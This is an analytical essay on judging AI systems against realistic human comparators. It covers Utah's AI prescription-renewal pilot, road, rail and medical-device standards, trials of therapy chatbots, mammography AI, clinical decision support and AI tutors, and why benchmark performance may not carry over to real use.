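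A cap on users is more necessary for AI than for drugs, because drug companies are often reluctant to supply patients before approval, whereas a chatbot company generally wants as many users as it can get. A rule that limited charges to direct costs and banned claims of effectiveness, as Right to Try does for drugs, would weaken the company's incentive to add users. None of these limits work well for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot cap the number of people who discuss their depression with it without also restricting other users. Developers can release such models in stages, but the stages restrict who gets the model and seldom restrict what they use it for.

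Limiting harm to the person who consents is the hardest condition to recreate. A therapy chatbot mainly endangers its user, though one that encourages a violent delusion can also endanger the user's family. Legal advice routinely affects other people. If a chatbot invents a precedent and a tenant cites it in court, the landlord may have to pay a lawyer to expose the error, and other cases wait while the judge deals with it. If a parent follows bad advice in a custody dispute, the child, who never consented to the risk, may lose time with that parent.

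Developers could reduce these harms by checking every citation against a legal database and by limiting the chatbot to explaining forms and deadlines. The harm from bad advice about a deadline would then fall mostly on the user. Lawmakers who copied Right to Try's immunity for manufacturers would still have to let outsiders sue, because the landlord and the child never agreed to the risk.

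## Which comparison should decide

An AI that renews prescriptions less carefully than a good doctor can still help a person who has run out of blood-pressure tablets and has no doctor, but a patient who already has a good doctor could be worse off switching to it. The AI makes the same errors in both cases, but the two patients differ in the care they would get without it.

Suppose 1,000 people a month ask to renew a prescription. Renewal is safe for 900 of them, but the other 100 have a problem, such as failing kidneys, that a doctor should check first. The figures in the table are invented.

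| Who handles the requests | Safe requests renewed promptly (of 900) | Unsafe requests renewed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The overworked service people really get | 700 | 25 |
| An average doctor with time for each request | 800 | 12 |
| A careful doctor | 880 | 3 |
| The AI today | 850 | 10 |
| The AI in six months | 870 | 5 |

Today's AI makes more prompt renewals and fewer unsafe ones than the existing service or the average doctor, but the careful doctor does better than the AI on both measures. Compared with no service, the AI adds 850 prompt renewals and 10 unsafe ones, which is worthwhile unless one unsafe renewal does at least as much harm as 85 missed ones.

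A six-month wait for the better version would mean 900 fewer prompt renewals and 90 more unsafe ones, even though the last row seems to favour waiting. Patients would have to rely on the existing service in the meantime. If today's version were released now, the better one would still replace it in six months, unless the release caused a delay. As with the AI triage tool described earlier, waiting makes sense mainly if installation costs are high.

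### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has had to decide what to compare a real product of this kind against. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there for $4 each. Normally only licensed professionals may do this, but Doctronic operates in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial period in which the state waives some rules for a named product. The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start or change a treatment, or to renew controlled substances or injections.

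Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a plan to reduce doctors' checks in stages. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests for each group of drugs before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone except when its rules require it to call a clinician, although the state says doctors will still check a random sample.

In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to immediately suspend the programme, which they had learned of only after it went live. They compared it with a careful doctor who treats each renewal as a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

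The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the programme was already operating "safely at the standard of care". That was a fair answer for the first phase but not for the later ones. Public Citizen (2026), which supported the board, objected in May that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

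#### The argument over medical records

Doctronic can look up in a national database which drugs pharmacies have dispensed to a patient. A full medical record might also show worsening kidney test results, an allergic reaction or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which runs the sandbox, considered whether to require the AI to check such records.

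The office argued that requiring a patient's full record would hold the AI to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels". It said many people already get drugs from someone who hasn't seen their full record. Emergency doctors often prescribe without it. Doctors covering for a colleague approve renewals from a queue, with little review of each patient, and online doctors renew drugs for people they have never met. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone.

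The office then conceded that this was "not a complete defense". An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist can talk to them in person and may remember them. Emergency prescriptions are also usually for short courses of treatment, whereas Doctronic renews drugs for chronic disease, where a patient's history matters most. The office also acknowledged that little national data exists on how closely doctors review each renewal, so the quality of the reviews it was comparing the AI with was largely unknown.

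Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, points out another difference in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Pharmacists can dispense refills but generally may not renew prescriptions. Mello doesn't dismiss the pilot, though, because patients who email for a renewal are asking an overloaded prescriber for unpaid work, and many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time.

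The office set out three options:

- **Option A:** The AI may renew a prescription only if Doctronic can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these steps, but patients may decline and still get the renewal. Doctronic records their reasons.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

The office chose B, worried that A would shut out people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah's adults. This overstates the problem, because those people could still have used the service under A by accepting the free appointment. Only people who could not or would not take the call would have lost access, and the office did not estimate how many there would be.

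The office also reasoned that Doctronic's list already left out the drugs for which full records matter most. Yet in the same memorandum, it proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots. A stricter standard for riskier drugs is sensible, but the need for one suggests that the original list was less safe than the office assumed.

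None of the three options gives the job to someone else, such as a pharmacist. An expert quoted by Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and Doctronic's AI cannot. If Utah could let pharmacists renew routine prescriptions at a similar cost, that would be a better comparison than waiting for an overworked doctor. Doctronic would still have the advantage of being available all night.

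#### What the first five months showed

The state published results in May. Reports of them give doctors' rate of agreement with the AI's renewals as either 91% or 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that the first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting those second reviews, at least one doctor agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. The table applies the state's percentages to 100 typical requests.

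| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI too cautious | 9 |

The 91% figure is the better measure because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites only the 97% figure and calls the review "very reasonable".

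Even 91% may be as good as one could expect. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That puts the AI level with the average professional, at least when the professional has the same information. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case from what the AI had gathered. They could ask for a missing test but might not know about a problem the patient hadn't mentioned. The state has since begun an independent review.

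The results also don't show whether patients are better off. The office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, but an AI renewal helps with this only if the patient would otherwise have missed doses. A patient whose doctor would have renewed the drug the same afternoon gains only convenience. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

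#### The position in late 2026

Perrone (2026) reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. None of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor. The state has since formed a working group with the licensing board. The American College of Physicians (2026) had urged the board in June to press for safeguards that preserve doctors' oversight.

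The service is still small. From January to September it received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. In the first five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The two figures probably measure different things, since some patients may give up before the AI reaches a recommendation.

Utah is expanding the experiment anyway. In October it announced outside evaluators and new pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

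On 24 November, the state published a draft law that would allow AI to prescribe without "meaningful review" only in the sandbox. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that such review would require a clinician to judge each output before it reached the patient. Checking a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count, so Doctronic's later phases would be lawful only in the sandbox. Utah would accept comparison with ordinary, imperfect care during a supervised trial but require a clinician's judgement everywhere else. The legislature will consider the draft in 2027.

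### Valuing hits and misses separately

The comparator also determines which of an AI's errors people blame on it. Lehner and Yeo build this into the standard calculation of expected utility, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In the standard calculation, a missed illness has the same value whether or not a doctor would have caught it.

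Lehner and Yeo value counterfactual misses and counterfactual hits separately. Such a miss can carry a penalty on top of the harm to the patient, and such a hit can carry a bonus on top of the benefit. For patients, the penalty and bonus may both be zero. For the clinic, as in their cancer-screening model, the penalty can be large, while the bonus is usually small.

Consider two hypothetical tools for spotting the 100 unsafe renewals, used in a clinic whose staff now catch 60 of them.

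| Unsafe requests | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the staff now and by the tool | 60 | 45 |
| Caught only by the tool (counterfactual hits) | 10 | 30 |
| Caught only by the staff now (counterfactual misses) | 0 | 15 |
| Total the tool catches | 70 | 75 |

If every catch is worth one point, replacing the staff's check with tool A gains 10 points and replacing it with tool B gains 15, so patients should prefer B. Suppose the clinic suffers an extra penalty of *k* points for each counterfactual miss and gets no bonus for hits. Tool A is still worth 10 points to the clinic, but tool B is worth 15 − 15*k*. If *k* is more than a third of a point, the clinic prefers A to B. If *k* is more than one point, the clinic would rather keep its present system than use B, although B would catch 15 more problems than the present system does.

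Tool B is useful because it detects things the staff overlook, but it also misses some things they notice. Lehner and Yeo find more generally that when people and an AI often disagree, combining their judgements can greatly benefit the people they serve and still leave the institution worse off. Institutions that fear blame therefore favour tools that imitate existing practice, including its mistakes.

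The penalty also depends on whom people imagine in the AI's place. Tool A misses no problems that the present staff would have caught. But a careful doctor would catch 95 of the 100 problems, including at least 25 that tool A misses. A journalist or juror who already knows how a case ended can easily picture that doctor.

Some decision-makers apply such a penalty because they believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and others because they fear being caught. They could find out which reason is theirs by asking whether they would still apply the penalty if nobody could trace the misses to them.

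### The comparators in law

Regulators for road, rail and medicine have chosen different comparators. The FDA's entry below comes from its discussion paper on generative AI, so it is only a proposal.

| Source | Comparator | Test |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers | The cars are at least as safe, and they make the roads safer than they would otherwise be |
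| German ethics commission on automated driving, 2017 | Human driving | The cars promise less harm overall, a "positive balance of risks" |
| European rail practice, from a French principle | An equivalent existing system | The new system's total risk is no higher |
| FDA discussion paper, 2026 | The consensus of a panel of clinicians, or the median clinician | The device performs comparably |

Suppose that over the same distance, average drivers have 100 serious crashes, careful and competent drivers have 60, and an automated car has 80. The car meets the German test because it has a positive balance of risks, but it fails the first part of the British test, even if it would make the roads safer.

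A careful driver who switches to this car becomes a third more likely to crash, while a driver who would otherwise have 150 crashes over the same distance nearly halves their risk. The effect on road safety therefore depends on who switches. If mainly careful drivers do, the car could make the roads more dangerous even though it is safer than the average driver.

The British test would protect careful drivers from switching to a car that drives worse than they do, but it would also keep that car from dangerous drivers, even if it drives better than they do. It is also harder to apply, because crash statistics don't record which drivers were careful and competent. Researchers could leave out crashes that involved alcohol or speeding, but they would have to guess which ones involved tiredness or inattention.

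The rail principle is called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good". Because the comparison is overall, engineers can accept more accidents of one kind in return for fewer of another. The principle works well for railways, where a new train usually replaces an older one with a long safety record. For a new technology, there may be no equivalent system to compare it with. The standard also rises with each improvement. Once the automated car with 80 crashes was in service, a cheaper one with 90 would fail the test, although it would still be safer than the average human driver.

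For medical devices, a panel can be a much higher standard than a median clinician. Suppose three doctors each diagnose 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority view would be right about 90% of the time. A device that was right 85% of the time would be more accurate than each doctor but less accurate than the panel. In practice, doctors tend to find the same cases difficult, so the panel's advantage would be smaller.

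A panel is useful for deciding what the right answer was, particularly when no test can settle it. But it is too strict a standard for allowing a device into use if patients would otherwise see one doctor. The median clinician is closer to what those patients would get, provided the FDA uses the right group of clinicians. For example, it should compare a skin-cancer program meant for family doctors' offices with family doctors, even if dermatologists would do better.

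### Therapy chatbots and their control groups

In a clinical trial, the control group supplies the comparator. Trials of therapy chatbots have used very different ones, and the results vary accordingly.

| Chatbot | Participants | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot (2017) | 70 students | An e-book about depression | Depression fell more with the chatbot; anxiety fell in both groups |
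| Fido (2024) | 81 young adults with mild symptoms | A self-help book | Both groups improved, with no clear difference |
| Therabot (2025) | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders | A waiting list | Symptoms fell much more with the chatbot |
| Limbic Care | 540 adults | A digital workbook of cognitive behavioural therapy | People used the chatbot more, but symptoms improved about equally |
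| Friend (2025) | 104 women with anxiety disorders in wartime Ukraine | A therapist, three times a week | Anxiety fell 30 to 35% with the chatbot and 45 to 50% with the therapist |

The Therabot trial, by Heinz and colleagues, was the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. After four weeks, participants with depression who used the chatbot had improved by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale, compared with 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference is large for this kind of treatment, but over 40% of the improvement among Therabot's users would probably have happened without it.

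Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can make the treatment look better than it is. Furukawa and colleagues (2014) pooled 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people whom researchers had simply left untreated. Perhaps people who expect treatment in a few weeks put off other ways of getting better. Much of this comparison was indirect, because few trials include both kinds of control group.

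The people in Therabot's control group were in much the same position as patients on a health service's waiting list, so the trial supports offering those patients the chatbot, at least with similar supervision. Staff monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in 28 times, 13 of them to correct something it had written. The trial is much weaker evidence for offering the chatbot to someone who could start a self-help course today. Fido and Limbic Care reduced symptoms no more than written material did, although people may persist longer with a chatbot they enjoy using.

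The Friend trial is the relevant comparison for people who would give up a therapist to use a chatbot. Anxiety fell about two-thirds as much with the chatbot as with the therapist, but the trial had no untreated group, and some of the women would have improved anyway. If anxiety would have fallen by 15% without treatment, the therapist accounted for at least 30 percentage points of the reduction and the chatbot for as little as 15, or half as much. The therapist also provided three hours a week, far more than most patients can get. A chatbot might compare better with the weekly or fortnightly sessions that a public health service can afford.

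What people do while they wait is changing too. Therabot was built on language models released in 2023, and anyone on a waiting list can now discuss their depression with a much more capable general-purpose chatbot. To justify its cost, a new therapy chatbot would have to help people more than the general-purpose chatbot they already have. Researchers could test this by giving the control group a general-purpose chatbot, or at least by recording who on the waiting list used one.

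## Whether performance in tests carries over into use

Before a system's release, most of the evidence about it comes from developers' tests of it on past cases with known answers. A hospital or school has to guess from those results how people will fare once staff, patients or pupils use the system. The guess can be badly wrong even if the test was fair and the system did well, because tests usually leave out the people who give the system information and decide what to do with its answers. Researchers have run large trials in ordinary use for only a few kinds of AI system, and the results range from clear benefit to apparent harm.

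### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with the AI detected 29% more cancers than double reading and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

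A higher detection rate does not prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm and the rate does not count the cancers that screening missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, the cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with the AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

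That is 12% fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The true rate with the AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI as no worse than double reading if they could rule out a 20% increase, so the AI narrowly passed. The trial is good evidence that the AI saves a great deal of work without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence for the university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases".

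Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but the benefit was smaller than that rise suggests. Combined with the interval-cancer rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, a gain of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Some were probably dangerous cancers that radiologists caught one screening round early, and others may have been harmless growths for which women then had treatment. Telling the two apart will take longer follow-up.

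False alarms did not increase. But the trial covered one AI product in one region of Sweden, and it was too small and too short to measure any effect on deaths. The task also suited a machine unusually well. Mammograms are standardised, nobody had to describe any symptoms, and a radiologist still read every image.

### Better notes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to check a clinician's notes during the visit. The tool shows a green light if it finds no concerns, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red light before continuing.

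*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records of a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. The study's main weakness is that the doctors judged the written records. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so a visit can look better on paper even if the patient gets the same care. When the clinics telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that may be due to chance. Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study themselves.

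In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failure, which included death and persistent symptoms, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

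Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the same result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both versions come from the trial, which randomised clinicians and ended up with the two groups unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but this result is also compatible with no benefit.

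The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the AI. But the trial found no clear improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how they treated high blood pressure. A hospital that judged the tool by its effect on notes would probably overestimate how much it helps patients.

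The tool may still be useful, though. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so there are few failures to prevent. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. By a standard calculation, that is roughly enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.8%. The tool costs four cents per patient, so even a benefit that small might be worth having.

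### Advice that experts ignore or follow too readily

Penda's result was disappointing partly because clinicians often didn't follow the tool's advice. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

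Penda had already redesigned the tool because of this problem. Clinicians had to click a button to consult the first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Even then, they often disregarded correct advice. Korom and colleagues explain that the timing of alerts mattered too, because clinicians were reluctant to change a plan they had already told the patient about.

People can also trust an AI too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI, and made some of its suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45%. In MASAI, a radiologist might likewise have looked less carefully at a mammogram marked "low risk", but the count of interval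 cancers would include any cancers missed for that reason.

Something similar may happen in schools. FutureEd reports a randomized trial in which pupils felt less motivated if their teachers had an AI assistant. Pupils of weaker teachers also scored lower in their final exams if the teacher had the assistant. Alp Sungu, the lead author, suspects that teachers use AI "as a crutch".

A test of the AI alone cannot detect under-trust or over-trust. To detect under-trust, researchers need a record of the advice and of what the person did next, as in the Penda trial. Over-trust is harder to observe in ordinary use, because a good system makes few mistakes for people to accept. Researchers can detect it by planting mistakes, as Dratsch and colleagues did, but this is safe only with past or simulated cases.

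### What users leave out

Members of the public also may not know which symptoms to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The table shows how often people or models named a relevant condition.

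| Who or what gave the answer | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The models, given the full scenario | 95% |
| The models, in conversation with a participant | About two-thirds |
| Participants who used a model, in their final answer | Less than 35% |
| The control group | About 47% |

Accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points because of what participants told the models, and by about as much again when participants chose among the models' suggestions. People often left out important details in their first message. The models typically offered several possible conditions, some of them wrong, and people couldn't tell which to believe. The models could also respond very differently to small changes in wording. Two participants described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

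The models did less well at deciding where a patient should go. On their own, they chose the right level of care in 56% of cases. Participants who used them did so in less than 45%, no better than the control group. For a symptom checker, choosing the right level of care matters more than diagnosis, because a patient who goes to hospital can get a diagnosis there.

The study's main weakness is that the participants were pretending to be ill. A real patient can notice a new symptom, answer a question about it and worry enough to keep asking. But real patients may also be confused, frightened or in pain, so they may not do better.

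Developers sometimes replace human testers with a second AI that plays the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients did much better than the real participants, so a company that relied on them would have overestimated its product. To detect a drop in performance between testing and real use, researchers need to randomly assign ordinary people to either the system or their usual source of advice, and keep the conversations to see where information was lost.

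### People whom the system turns away

When a system decides who gets something, its mistakes can go unnoticed. If a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. An algorithm that looks accurate for the people who were released or got loans may be much less accurate for everyone else.

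Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked around part of this problem. They studied 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release each person without cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a score that estimated the person's risk of missing court or being arrested again. The invented figures below show how the method works.

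| Outcome per 1,000 people arrested | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, then missed court or committed a crime | 140 | 130 |
| Released without cash bail, no trouble | 560 | 570 |
| Had to pay cash bail | 300 | 300 |

Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a score, so about the same number of people in each group would have caused trouble if released without cash bail. If the group with scores has 10 fewer of these people in the first row, it must have 10 more among the 300 who had to pay. Those 300 must then include 10 fewer people who would have caused no trouble. The score has therefore improved 20 decisions per 1,000, and we can calculate this without knowing how any particular person who had to pay would have behaved.

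In the real trial, Imai and colleagues found that the score did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. They also found that replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. This second finding is less direct because an algorithm would have released some people whom the judge did not. Nobody observed how those people would have behaved, so the researchers could only calculate limits on the algorithm's accuracy. The trial covered just one county, but Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

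This result contrasts with the older finding by Grove and colleagues that statistical methods usually forecast slightly better than clinicians. One possible explanation is that the judge knew things the score left out, such as the details of the alleged crime. A test that compares the score only with past records can't account for that knowledge.

Medicine can partly measure what a system misses. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, doctors eventually diagnosed many of the cancers that screening had missed, so the researchers could count them. The same approach would work for a skin-cancer program if the hospital checked cancer records for every patient it discharged. If no such records exist, an institution can accept a small random sample of the people the system would turn away, where that is safe, and track how they do.

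### Patients who differ from the test data

Even if everybody uses a system as intended, it may perform worse than in tests because the people or equipment differ from those in its test data. Epic's sepsis program, which missed two-thirds of cases at a Michigan hospital, had done much better in the company's own tests. A common measure of such programs is the chance that they rank a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 50%. Epic reported 76 to 83%, but Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) got 63% when they tested the program on more than 38,000 hospital stays.

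The input can also be worse than developers expected. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to screen patients for diabetic eye disease. The system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, but it rejected about a fifth of the photographs that nurses took, often because the rooms were badly lit. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist for another examination, even if their eyes were healthy.

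Hospitals can detect these problems cheaply by running the system in the background on their own patients before anyone acts on its output. A background run won't show how staff will respond to that output, so a system that does well should next be tested in a trial.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 found a gain, a small gain and an apparent loss. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* covers mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* tested Khanmigo, Khan Academy's built-in tutor, with pupils in Tennessee who were behind in mathematics. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, tested a study assistant built on GPT-4o at the University of Maryland. The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain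 of 0.26 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | Size and length | Comparator | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes, eight weeks | Ordinary mathematics lessons | Test scores rose by 0.26 SD | The tutor's maker helped run the trial, and the true gain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD |
| Tennessee | 18 schools, two years | Usual remedial sessions, often with other mathematics software | Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | No group used Khan Academy without the AI |
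| Maryland | 2,379 students and 30 instructors, one term | The same or similar courses without the tutor | Grades fell by 0.37 SD where both groups took the same course | Few students used the tutor, and there were few instructors to compare |

#### Who used the tutor

In Sierra Leone, teachers set the topic, put pupils in pairs with a shared device and led a discussion afterwards. The trial had a monitor at every school to charge the devices and fix technical problems. About 69% of pupils completed the 12 hours the researchers had requested. A ministry that bought the tutor without the monitors and training might get much less use out of it.

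In a Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, 96% of pupils tried it, but the typical pupil used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The pupils' gain was similar to what earlier research would predict from practice on Khan Academy without AI, so the trial offers little evidence that the tutor helped.

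Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" a different figure from the Tennessee trial, a gain of 0.14 SD. This is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The figure is legitimate, but a school deciding whether to buy the software should expect the trial's lower figure unless it can keep its pupils in the programme for longer than the schools in the trial did.

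Low use cannot explain the loss in Maryland, because a tutor should have no effect on students who never open it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor. If all the harm was to those students, each would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. A loss that large is not credible for a tool that many of them opened only once.

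The tutor could have harmed other students indirectly, for example if instructors relied on it and did less themselves. Students' recorded participation on the course website, which includes quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 SD. But with only 30 instructors, the ones with the tutor may also have happened to mark more strictly or set fewer online activities. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, and better evidence that students may not use a tutor that their university provides.

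Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university had planned to offer the assistant to all 40,000 of its students. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still withholding it. That seems reasonable, because students lose little by waiting when they can already use other chatbots.

#### What the tutor replaced

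Differences between the control groups help explain why the gain was larger in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and the control classes there had ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the devices or the paired work. In Tennessee, many pupils in the control group were already using other mathematics software, so the AI had less to add.

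In Sierra Leone, pupils who started lower in mathematics gained less, even though the alternative available to them was poor. The gain shrank by about 0.2 SD for each standard deviation lower a pupil started. If that pattern held all the way down, a pupil who began 1.3 SD below average would have gained nothing.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, made the comparison that the Tennessee trial lacked by randomly assigning more than 6,000 pupils in the same school district to practise with or without AI help on the same software. The most encouraging result on a test a week later was a gain among pupils who had AI help and also had to master each exercise before moving on. The gain was only marginally significant and was concentrated in material the pupils had practised.

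#### How teachers set it up

Maryland's instructors could choose a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two still had it on at the end of term. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

When instructors design the AI, the results can be much better. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly in supervised paper exams, where students could not use AI. The researchers compared how much each class's results changed from previous years with the change in control classes, which helps remove differences between strict and lenient instructors.

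Human encouragement alone may not be enough to get people to use a system. *Access is Not Enough* (2026), which covers two trials of an AI reading platform for young children, reports that nearly half of the pupils left to use the platform independently never did, even though schools had set aside time for it. Adding a human tutor to keep pupils engaged raised use by only one to four minutes a week.

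*StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school, so these failures don't mean that an AI cannot teach. But its participants had agreed to be tutored, whereas a school has to persuade reluctant pupils to ask for help.

A school can't avoid this problem by looking only at the pupils who use a tutor. Barshay describes a study of about 6,000 pupils in Arizona, in which those who regularly practised with an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But the regular users may have been keener to begin with. The remedy is to assign access at random and count everyone offered it, whether or not they used it, as all three of the main trials did.

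### Old trials and current models

Almost every system in these trials is now out of date. Penda, Bean and colleagues, and the University of Maryland all used GPT-4o, which is far behind the current best models. MASAI enrolled its last women in 2022 and published its final results in 2026. When a product changes fast, the version tested in a long trial will often be obsolete by the time the results are published.

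In Bean and colleagues' study, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had all the facts, so greater medical knowledge could raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points. A model that asked about missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation could recover much more of the performance lost when people used the models. Current models may well do both better, but a higher medical exam score is poor evidence that they do. Repeating the experiment would be much quicker than repeating the MASAI trial, since each participant needs only a short session and no medical follow-up.

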